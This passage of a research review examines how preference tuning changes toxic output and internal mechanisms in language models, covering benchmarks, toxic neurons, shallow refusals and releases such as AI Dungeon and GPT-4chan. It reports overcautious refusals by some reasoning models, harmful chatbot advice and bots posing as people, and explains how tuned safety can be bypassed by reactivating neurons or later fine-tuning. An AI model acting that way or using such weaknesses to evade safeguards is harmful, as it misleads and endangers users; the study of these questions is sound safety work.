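A natural remedy is to collect comparisons that take harmlessness into account. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released such a dataset in 2022, called HH for "helpfulness and harmlessness". Each record contains a conversation with an assistant and two possible replies, one chosen and one rejected. In one conversation, the user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a shop. The assistant says in the chosen reply that it knows nothing about such theft, and discusses security cameras in the rejected one. InstructGPT's labelers, who put helpfulness first, might easily have chosen the other reply.

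In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested whether training on these comparisons makes a model less toxic. They used four base models, three Pythia models and Llama-7B, with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model with SFT on the chosen replies from about 100,000 records, then tuned one copy with PPO and another with DPO.

Each model then wrote five continuations for each of about 1,200 prompts from the set that Gehman and colleagues marked as challenging, and about 1,200 non-toxic ones. Expected maximum toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible, varied between models and probably lay within the margin of error. The result was the same when the accompanying instructions encouraged toxic language.

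Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trace this to the data. According to the Perspective API, 5.7% of the chosen replies are toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT teaches the model to imitate the chosen replies, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO then learn from the difference between chosen and rejected replies. That difference favours less toxic text, but it is too small to guarantee an overall improvement.

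The same percentages show that a model can learn little about toxicity from this data. A pair is informative about toxicity only if exactly one reply is toxic, which can be true of at most 5.7% + 8.6% = 14.3% of pairs. In some of those pairs, the preferred reply is the toxic one. If toxicity in the two replies were independent, the rejected reply would be the toxic one in only 61% of the informative pairs. The true figure is probably higher, because a provocative user makes both replies more likely to be toxic, and pairs with two toxic replies aren't counted.

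The test prompts also differ from the training data. HH consists of conversations, whereas in the test the model completes a sentence from a web page. A model could learn to be more careful with users who want to steal and still continue a rude sentence with more rude text.

Another possible reason is that the researchers adjusted the two largest models in very small steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was 2 × 10⁻⁸ in every stage. Ouyang and colleagues used a rate nearly 500 times as high for SFT on their 6-billion-parameter model. But the training clearly changed the models in other ways. When asked whether they agreed with statements that stereotype a group, they answered yes less than 40% of the time before tuning and more than 80% afterwards. The researchers suggest that training the models to be helpful made them more likely to agree with whatever a user claims.

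Toxicity scores easily miss harmful output such as polite agreement with a prejudice. On average, tuning also made the models 25% less accurate on a test of truthfulness and 12% more likely to leak private information, but 31% better at recognising immoral actions.

The conclusion that general preference data doesn't guarantee less toxic text seems sound, at least for small models. It also fits the result for Olmo-1B, the clean-text model whose toxicity score barely changed after DPO on general pairs. Preference tuning could still reduce toxicity with different data. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju point out that the developers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 used private preference data with additional safety labels.

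### Released models, with and without tuning

Companies often release models they have tuned on private data, so other researchers can compare them with base models. In the broadest comparison, *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 62 models in 17 languages. They made 425,000 prompts by cutting web documents in half. These prompts average about 400 tokens, compared with about 12 in Gehman and colleagues' set, so a model has far more evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. For the main test, they used 5,000 prompts per language and drew ten continuations of each.

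They report average toxicity, which is the mean score of all continuations and not only of the worst ones. The lowest and highest averages were:

| Model | Type | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | tuned | 0.078 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | tuned | 0.088 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | tuned | 0.091 |
| OpenHathi-7B | base | 0.327 |
| Pythia-12b | base | 0.327 |
| Pythia-6.9b | base | 0.328 |

Across the whole collection, Jain and colleagues found that both instruction tuning and preference tuning reduce toxicity. The choice between preference-tuning methods made no significant difference. This is expected in theory, because RLHF and DPO share the same KL-penalised optimum, which depends on the preferences and the starting model. A developer who wants less toxic text should therefore probably put more effort into the preference comparisons than into the algorithm.

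The fourfold gap between the extremes overstates the effect of tuning, since the models also differ in their pretraining. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, one of the two corpora that supplied the prompts, so their training data may have included some of the original toxic continuations.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks worse. In the languages with the most available text, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a tuned OpenAI model, had a slightly higher average toxicity than bloomz-7b1, a multilingual model (0.197 against 0.182), but was less likely to write any toxic continuation in ten attempts at a prompt (26% of prompts against 34%). One explanation is that GPT-3.5-Turbo's ten answers to a prompt resemble one another, so its toxic answers are concentrated on fewer prompts. Tuning tends to make a model's answers more alike. In Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju's experiments, the perplexity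 of the models' own output fell after tuning, meaning the text was more predictable.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, makes two direct comparisons of a base model with its own tuned version. The prompts came from DecodingTrust, a set of tests for trustworthiness, and Perspective scored the output.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
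|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu define toxicity probability as the average toxicity score, expressed as a percentage. They also describe expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach, and report a value of 0.84 for the base Llama 3.1 on toxic prompts. An average of 98.75% can't exceed a maximum of 0.84, so at least one of these definitions must be wrong. The percentages look like toxicity probabilities in the usual sense.

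If that is right, and the researchers drew the usual 25 continuations per prompt, the rate of toxic continuations can be estimated by assuming equal risk for every prompt. After toxic prompts, tuning would have cut the rate by three quarters, from about 16% for the base Llama to about 4% for the Instruct version. After non-toxic prompts, it would have cut the rate by nearly nine tenths, from about 0.9% to 0.1%. With fewer continuations, the implied improvement on toxic prompts would be smaller.

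The tuned Llama and Mistral models are clearly less toxic than their base versions and, as far as the reported set-up shows, they weren't prompted to be respectful. This is a better result than InstructGPT's. The Llama and Mistral developers may have used preferences that penalised abuse more, but the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Tuned models that still write toxic text

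The Instruct models still produce some toxic text even though they can recognise it. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, asked models to sort statements from ToxiGen into toxic and harmless. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B missed none of the toxic statements but wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones. The Instruct version also missed none and wrongly flagged only 1.1%.

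The researchers then used ToxiGen prompts as a stress test and scored the outputs of four Instruct models. Between 33.7% and 39.5% of the outputs scored above 50% for toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest rate, although it was the best at recognising toxic statements. These percentages are shares of all outputs, so they indicate much more toxicity than toxicity probabilities of a similar size would. The researchers didn't run base models on this test, so the results don't show how much tuning reduced toxicity.

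Zhang, Jiang and Zou used the models' skill at recognition to train them further. In their method, a model goes through these steps:

1. It writes freely, marks the expressions in its own text that it considers toxic, and compiles the most frequent into a list.
2. As it answers new prompts, a program checks each word against the list.
3. If a listed word appears, the model judges whether the whole sentence is toxic.
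4. If it is, the model rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version.

The researchers paired each original sentence with its rewrite, marked the rewrite as the preferred answer, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They compared this with DPO on two existing sets of pairs: ParaDetox, which people helped to write, and DetoxLLM, which ChatGPT generated.

| Share of outputs scored as toxic | Before | After ParaDetox | After DetoxLLM | After the model's own rewrites |
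|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

All three sets of pairs helped every model. These pairs were designed to contrast toxic text with a milder version. DPO had almost no net effect with the HH data, where at most one pair in seven could be informative about toxicity. The comparison isn't controlled, since the models, prompts and amount of training also differed, but it supports the view that the content of the preferences matters most.

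The advantage of the models' own rewrites over the rival pairs is harder to judge because the test material closely resembled the training material. The researchers created the rewrites from 20,000 ToxiGen samples and tested on 4,000 others from the same collection. Although toxic outputs were less frequent after this training, the worst output of every model still scored above 90%.

### Toxicity in reasoning models

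Many developers now train a tuned model further to reason step by step before it answers. This training is usually meant to improve the model's mathematics or coding, and that goal does not include preventing toxic output. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with matching Instruct models. They used about 1,200 of the toxic prompts and scored the final answers but not the reasoning.

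| Type of model | Expected toxicity, neutral instruction | Expected toxicity, told not to be toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct models | 17.72% | 13.46% |
| SFT on examples of reasoning | 41.93% | 40.89% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 31.37% | 20.89% |
| Distillation from a stronger reasoning model | 20.28% | 13.77% |

Distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's output, stayed close to the Instruct models. SFT on examples of reasoning more than doubled toxicity and almost removed the effect of the instruction. The SFT models resemble GPT-3 in this respect, since its text was no milder when it was told to be respectful. InstructGPT improved in the toxicity test mainly because it followed that instruction, and further training can apparently undo such gains.

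The SFT models also behaved strangely on other tests, so more than their politeness had changed. They refused to answer 83% of short questions about whether an action was wrong, compared with 0.5% for the Instruct models, and they answered almost no questions about recent news correctly. Some of the toxicity could come from the form of the answers, because a model that restates an abusive prompt before responding to it would get a high toxicity score even if it added no abuse.

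The rise under GRPO is harder to explain in theory. If a reward depends only on whether an answer to a problem is correct, the ideal KL-penalised solution leaves the odds of toxic text unchanged wherever toxic and polite answers earn the same reward. But actual training adjusts parameters that affect all of a model's behaviour, and a reward for solving equations doesn't penalise side effects on other prompts. Kini and colleagues found a similar rise in a model trained on code, so the effect isn't specific to mathematics. The safety-trained Olmo models that refused fewer harmful requests after learning to find common divisors seem to show a similar side effect.

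Kini and colleagues propose KL divergence from the Instruct model as a warning sign. With the neutral instruction, their estimate for 1.5-billion-parameter models on the toxicity prompts was 474 after SFT, 357 after distillation and 346 after GRPO. SFT produced the largest divergence and the largest rise in toxicity. But the distilled model diverged slightly more than the GRPO model, even though distillation raised average toxicity by less than three percentage points and GRPO raised it by almost fourteen. The toxicity averages cover several models and the divergences only one of each type, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, it makes sense that the size of a change is a poor guide to its direction. Long reasoning also inflates the divergence, because small differences at each token add up.

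Models with 70 billion parameters were too expensive to test, so these results may not carry over to the largest reasoning models. Those models may also receive further safety training after they learn to reason.

### Milder continuations, refusals and changes of format

A lower toxicity score after tuning can come about in three ways. The model may continue the prompt with milder text, it may refuse, or it may write something that isn't really a continuation. Suppose that 10% of a base model's continuations of some prompts are toxic, and that three tuned models all reduce the measured rate to 4%:

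| Behaviour of the tuned model | Outputs that continue the prompt | Toxic share of those | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues every prompt with milder text | 100% | 4% | 4% |
| Refuses 60% of the time | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Makes a harmless remark about the prompt 60% of the time | 40% | 10% | 4% |

A classifier gives all three models the same score, but when they continue a prompt, only the model in the top row writes less toxic text than the base model. The other two write text as toxic as the base model's.

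InstructGPT's human ratings provide the best evidence of milder continuations, because labelers rated continuity (how well the output followed from the prompt) as well as toxicity. Both ratings are necessary because the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model scored best on toxicity but worst on continuity, and would have seemed the most successful model if labelers had rated only toxicity.

Refusal probably explains part of the improvement in recent Instruct models, whose developers train them to decline abusive requests. A refusal prevents an insult to a chatbot user just as well as a milder continuation does, but it makes the model less useful to a novelist who needs an angry character or a moderator who wants a hostile comment summarised. Refusing also doesn't always keep the toxicity score low. In one example from Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, the model completes the insult begun in the prompt and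 then says it can't engage with that kind of language.

Prompt format can affect measured toxicity even if a model never refuses. Base models often receive a sentence fragment as plain text, while Instruct models receive the same fragment as a user's message. An Instruct model might reply to the message, ask what the user wants, or explain that the sentence is offensive. Output length also has an effect, because a short output has less room for an insult. Among the multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared by language, bloomz-560m had the lowest toxicity, but its outputs averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers suspect that its low toxicity may reflect short, poor-quality text.

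A change of format can also raise the toxicity score. If a tuned model quotes an abusive sentence to criticise it, the classifier may count the quotation as toxic and give the model a higher score than one that politely changes the subject.

Researchers could separate these effects by reporting how often each model refuses, how long its outputs are, and how toxic its continuations are. The toxicity figure can mislead, because a model that refuses the worst prompts is scored only on the milder ones. The fairest comparison would use only the prompts that both the base model and the tuned model continued, with human readers judging whether each output was a continuation.

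## What preference tuning changes inside the network

A lower toxicity score can't show whether tuning has removed a model's ability to write toxic text or only made the model use it less often. The second is more likely in theory, because the ideal tuned model keeps some probability for every answer the starting model could give. InstructGPT evidently kept the ability, since it wrote more offensive text than GPT-3 when told to. Researchers have compared the internal activity of models before and after tuning to find out what changes.

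### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) studies GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. For each token, the model keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's 24 layers adds to this vector twice. Attention heads first add information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in the vocabulary and gives a higher probability to tokens whose vectors match it better.

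An MLP consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in this model. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the residual stream, the neuron adds

m v, where m = g(x · k)

The function g lets large positive inputs through and turns negative ones into values near zero. The key therefore determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector determines what it adds. If e is a token's vocabulary vector, the neuron multiplies that token's probability by exp(m e · v) before the model rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if e · v is 0.5 and the activation m is 4, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.

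Lee and colleagues searched for neurons that promote toxic text in three steps:

1. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier like the ones Li and colleagues used on models with and without 4chan text, on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe finds a single direction in the last layer's residual stream that best separates the two kinds of comment.
2. They compared this direction with the value vectors of all 98,304 neurons and kept the 128 most similar.
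3. They listed the tokens that each of these vectors promotes most.

Many of the vectors promote a recognisable kind of abusive language. One promotes swearwords, another sexual terms, and a third words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical".

The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but this is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses the probe's direction when it writes. If 90% of the comments were harmless, a probe that called everything harmless would score 90%. A better test is to subtract the direction from the last layer and see whether the model writes less toxic text. On the 1,199 challenging prompts from Gehman and colleagues' set, this reduced average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting the value vector of a single toxic neuron instead reduced it to 0.305. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to about 23.5, so the model could still write ordinary text.

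### What DPO changed

The researchers then tuned GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of continuations. For each of 24,576 prompts from Wikipedia, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one was a toxic continuation they produced by steering GPT-2 with the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and reduced average toxicity to 0.208.

Preference tuning barely changed the parameters. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the toxic neurons' keys and values. But the toxic neurons were much less active, because the residual stream had shifted slightly and matched their keys less well. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset.

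The offset comes from very small changes to the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons are inactive on any given prompt, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation rather than zero. If an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1 and DPO moves its value vector by −0.001 along some direction, the neuron adds 0.0001 in that direction. Together, 20,000 such neurons add 2.

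Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without erasing them. When they made seven of these neurons easier to activate in the tuned model, toxicity returned to 0.458, about its level before tuning, with almost no change in perplexity. Toxic words can also still rank high in the tuned model's predictions. After the prompt "Holy", the original GPT-2's most likely next word was a swearword. After DPO, the most likely word was "cow", but the swearword still ranked fourth.

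One suggested explanation for the small parameter changes is the KL penalty. It may contribute, but it applies to the model's output probabilities and not directly to its parameters. A short training run with small steps would also keep the parameters close to their starting values.

The conference version of *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* adds Llama 2 7B. The toxic neurons in this model also remained after DPO, but earlier layers added no offset. In Llama 2, a neuron's activation is the product of two components, one of which acts as a gate, and DPO lowered both for the toxic neurons. Average toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.138. Two ways of reactivating the neurons raised it to 0.217 and 0.244, undoing 36% and 48% of the reduction. Toxic neurons may therefore explain less of DPO's effect in Llama 2 than the GPT-2 experiment suggests.

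### A change spread over the whole network

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect depends on toxic neurons. They tuned four base models on the same pairs Lee and colleagues used. Then, in each untuned model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked by lowering these neurons' activations, this change alone should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO.

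| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

An earlier analysis, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the share at 31.8%. Both results mean most of the reduction comes from elsewhere.

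This result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that reactivating seven neurons made GPT-2 toxic again. A neuron can produce toxic text when it is active enough, even if quieting it was only a small part of what DPO did.

According to Yang and colleagues, DPO slightly changes the activation of neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons push the residual stream less in the toxic direction than before, and the rest push it more, for a net reduction. Some of the neurons that reduce toxicity promote toxic words and become less active, while others point opposite to the toxic direction and become more active.

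When the researchers applied only the helpful changes to the untuned models, the reduction in toxicity was 85% to 121% of the reduction from DPO. They had selected every neuron that moved in the right direction and left out those that moved in the wrong one, which makes this result less impressive. A second experiment is more convincing because it used no information from the tuned models. The researchers adjusted the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, based on how each neuron aligned with the probe. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the originals.

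Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, so a small disturbance anywhere in the network might expose them, but their experiments don't test this. A change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons could instead be harder to undo by accident, since no single neuron matters much.

Their analysis also depends on treating toxicity as one direction. When they used three directions for GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another. The conclusion that the change is widely distributed seems safe, but the sorting of neurons into helpful and unhelpful ones seems less reliable.

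### The first few tokens of an answer

Tuning also changes a model's predictions more at the start of a harmful answer than later in it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. They measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at every token of the answer and found that it was much larger over the first few tokens.

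Those first tokens usually decide whether the model refuses. The tuned Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies. The base models also mostly gave safe replies when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal:

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama 2 7B, harmful replies | Gemma 7B, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
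| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to contain the refused content, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Tuning can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

The formula for the ideal tuned model predicts the same thing if the reward is equally low for every answer that begins harmfully, however it continues. Tuning then divides the probabilities of all these answers by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. The tuned model would seldom begin that way, but when it did, it would continue exactly as the starting model would. Changing the later tokens requires a higher reward for answers that begin harmfully but then stop and refuse.

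Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training seldom includes answers that start to help with something harmful and then refuse, because people don't naturally write them. In RLHF, the model is scored on answers it generates itself, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, few harmful openings are left to penalise. When the researchers added training examples that turn from harmful text to a refusal, the differences between the tuned and base models extended further into the answer.

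DPO can also suppress unsafe tokens more strongly later in a response if developers train the model in stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, staged DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

A tuned model's internal activity may still indicate that text is harmful even where its output changes little. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through harmful answers, the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, and trained probes on the model's activity at those tokens. The probes separated harmful from harmless text better when the tokens were inserted further into the answer. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

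These results all concern harmful requests, which a model can refuse in its first words. When a model continues a sentence from a web page, an insult can appear at any point, so tuning against toxicity may need to affect the whole continuation.

### Base models that refuse

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, as we would expect if tuning mostly makes refusals more likely. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their tuned versions, and counted replies that began with common refusal phrases. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the tuned models refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests.

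In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, tuning seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. The researchers computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activity on harmful and on harmless instructions. Adding the tuned model's direction to the base model's activity made the base model refuse much more often, and removing it nearly eliminated the refusals.

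One possible cause is that recent web text contains transcripts of ChatGPT and other assistants, including their refusals. A base model trained on these transcripts would predict a refusal after a similar request. The developers' choice of training data may also have contributed. Commenters on the post note that Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen 2, the successor to one of the tested models, included instructions and text written by earlier models.

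LLaMA 1 7B was trained on web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it refused about half of the requests, so assistant transcripts can't be the only cause of refusals. Its refusals were short and blunt, though, and the refusal direction transferred less well between its base and tuned versions. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference.

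The prompts probably matter too. The researchers laid out each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant, so the base model had to predict what an assistant would write. A comment under the post describes the same test on Pythia 12B, an older model. Pythia refused 13% of the requests, but it refused all of them when the prompt first described the assistant as helpful and polite. Many of these refusals were claims of not understanding or being unable to help. This fits Andreas's view, since the description is a clue about who is writing the text.

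Saying that base models comply and tuned models refuse is too simple, especially for recent models. Refusal rates for base models are also rough, since small changes to the prompt can alter them greatly.

### Harmful requests in base and Instruct models

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) looked for the parts of the network that respond to harmful requests. They used base and Instruct models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one that differed by a few words. For example, they paired a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with a request for one on making a book.

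They ran the model on the harmful request, replaced the activity of one component with its activity from the harmless run, and calculated the component's indirect effect:

|P − Q| − |P′ − Q|

P and Q are the next-token probabilities after the harmful and harmless requests, P′ is the probabilities after the replacement, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over the vocabulary. A positive value means the replacement moved the prediction closer to the one for the harmless request.

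In both base and Instruct models, the largest positive effects came from the MLPs in late layers, while most attention blocks had effects near zero. The effect of late MLPs was about 0.01 in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and 0.05 in the Instruct version. In Qwen2.5 7B it was about 0.15 in both. This would fit the idea that tuning adjusts mechanisms the base model already has.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about harm. The paired requests differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so replacing late activity might only change the subject from bombs to books. Pairs of harmless requests on different subjects would have served as a control.

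The measure also covers only the next token, which may come before the model has begun to answer. In the paper's example, the Instruct model's most likely next token after the bomb request was "calor", probably the start of "calorimeter", since a bomb calorimeter is a laboratory instrument. After a replacement in some late layers, it was "shelter". Ganguli and Moraffah interpret the change as a way around the model's safety training, but "bomb shelter" is also a harmless way to finish the user's sentence.

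### Drift back towards pretraining

Later fine-tuning can weaken safety training, even when the new examples are harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a property it calls elasticity, made up of resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the further tuning has moved a model from that distribution, the faster it returns when later training pushes it back.

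Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, because good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a model is trained on a large pretraining set, a small tuning set and an even smaller third set. As the third set grows, the model's fit to each of the first two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that set's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. OpenAI used less than 2% as much data for tuning as for pretraining, so the fit to the tuning data would worsen at least 50 times as fast, up to a constant factor.

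The theorem works better as an analogy than as an explanation, because it assumes the model compresses all the data together. Real training happens in stages, and Lu and colleagues' results show that the order matters a lot. If the amount of data alone determined behaviour, tuning would barely change a model.

The experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues found that the effects of tuning faded quickly at first under further training, then much more slowly as the model approached its pretraining distribution. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises another of their results, that training a model away from its tuned behaviour consistently gave a lower loss than training it towards that behaviour. Lu and colleagues' results also fit, since the protection from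 a fixed amount of safety text shrank as pretraining got longer.

### From small models to large ones

The two studies of toxic neurons used models with between 355 million and 8 billion parameters. Beam has 501 billion, more than sixty times as many as the largest of these. Small models are much easier to study because researchers can download them, retrain them and change individual neurons, but it isn't obvious which findings carry over to a model as large as Beam.

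The details of how DPO reduces toxicity probably don't generalize across models. The offset found in GPT-2 was missing from Llama 2 7B, and the share of DPO's effect that came from toxic neurons ranged from 2% to 24% across four models. In every model tested, DPO left the toxic neurons' value vectors almost unchanged, and most of its effect came from small changes outside those neurons. These two findings are more likely to generalize.

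These findings may depend on how much tuning a model receives. Lee and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on about 6,000 preference pairs on a single theme, while companies tune their models in several stages on far more varied data. Parameters that hardly change in a short run could change much more in a long one, which might then overwrite the toxic neurons.

Probes and interventions also have limits in models of any size. An accurate probe shows that the network contains information about toxicity, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also miss information that is present if the model represents it in a more complicated form than a single direction. An intervention shows that a component can change the output, but tuning may have worked through other components, as it mostly did in Yang and colleagues' four models.

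## What happened when base models were released to the public

After a public release, users choose the prompts and nobody else sees most of the output, unlike in a sampling test, where researchers choose the prompts and score every continuation. Four releases between 2019 and 2022 gave the public access to models without preference tuning. In each case, the operator or host later added filters, restricted access or switched to a different model.

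### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside customers in June 2020 through an API rather than publishing the model for download. OpenAI (2020) cited the risk of misuse as one reason, since it could end a customer's access but couldn't take back a published model. The API accepted any text prompt and returned a completion that matched the prompt's pattern, as expected of a base model.

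The first customers had to join a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended each application was, because a product that turns arbitrary prompts into large amounts of text is especially easy to misuse. OpenAI suggested safeguards such as human review, limits on length and topic, and filters on the output. These safeguards make a toxic continuation less likely to reach a reader without changing the model's probabilities.

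In September 2020, after Gehman and colleagues published their test, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that bias and toxicity were a hard problem for the whole industry. VentureBeat reported harmful advice too, saying that a chatbot testers had built on GPT-3 encouraged a hypothetical suicidal patient to kill themselves.

According to OpenAI figures reported by VentureBeat, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. That is about 300 million passages of 15 words, roughly the length of the samples in Gehman and colleagues' test. If just one passage in 100,000 were toxic, GPT-3 would have produced about 3,000 toxic passages a day.

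In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, saying that improved safeguards had made this possible. These included a free content filter that developers could apply to the model's output. OpenAI's rules prohibited content such as hate, harassment and the glorification of violence. They also prohibited adult content, because OpenAI's system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

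InstructGPT became the default model on OpenAI's API in January 2022, when about half of the API's traffic already went through it. Customers evidently found it more useful, but there is little sign that the switch made their output less harmful, since OpenAI had found harmful content equally rare from InstructGPT and GPT-3 on customers' prompts. These customers had agreed to OpenAI's rules, so the low rate applies to supervised use and doesn't show what GPT-3 would write for just anyone. OpenAI kept its filters and application reviews after the switch.

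### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, a text game from the startup Latitude, was one of the most open-ended uses of GPT-3. Players type what their character does or says, and the model writes the next part of the story. Latitude launched the game with GPT-2 in December 2019 and offered paying players a GPT-3 version in mid-2020. OpenAI promoted it as an example of what its technology could do, according to *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021).

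In spring 2021, OpenAI learned that some players were generating sexual content about children and told Latitude to act. Utah Business reports that Latitude began testing a filter on April 26 without telling players. The filter also caught harmless text, such as, according to TechSpot, a sentence in which a player turned on an "8-year-old laptop". Filtering was harder because Latitude wanted to keep allowing violence, profanity and sexual content between adults.

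An automated system also banned players, some of them wrongly, as Latitude later admitted in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. To comply with OpenAI's policy, moderators read players' private stories, which many players considered an invasion of privacy. In May, about 100 excerpts from private stories appeared on 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content about children.

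Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021. Under a new agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), requests that triggered OpenAI's filter went to Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes Latitude's later policy, which leaves private play unmoderated but limits what the model can generate.

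The harmful text had causes besides players' prompts. Latitude had fine-tuned its model for the game, and players found unsafe passages in the fine-tuning text. Latitude acknowledged that many players were not at fault. WIRED's report, copied in the AI Incident Database, also points to the web text used in pretraining, parts of which were unsuitable for minors. Bayes' rule suggests that all three contributed, but the published accounts don't show how much each did.

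### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan is the clearest public example of training text changing a model's output. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and machine learning researcher, made it by further training the base model GPT-J on /pol/, a 4chan board known for racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts. The dataset held over 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*. Kilcher still trained the model to predict the next token, as Gehman and colleagues did when they further trained GPT-2 on toxic text.

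Kilcher then had bots pose as people on /pol/ and post the model's output. According to The Gradient, they made more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Users worked out that a bot was posting, mainly because it posted so often and all over the board. The text itself was apparently close enough to the board's usual style to pass, which is what the next-token objective rewards.

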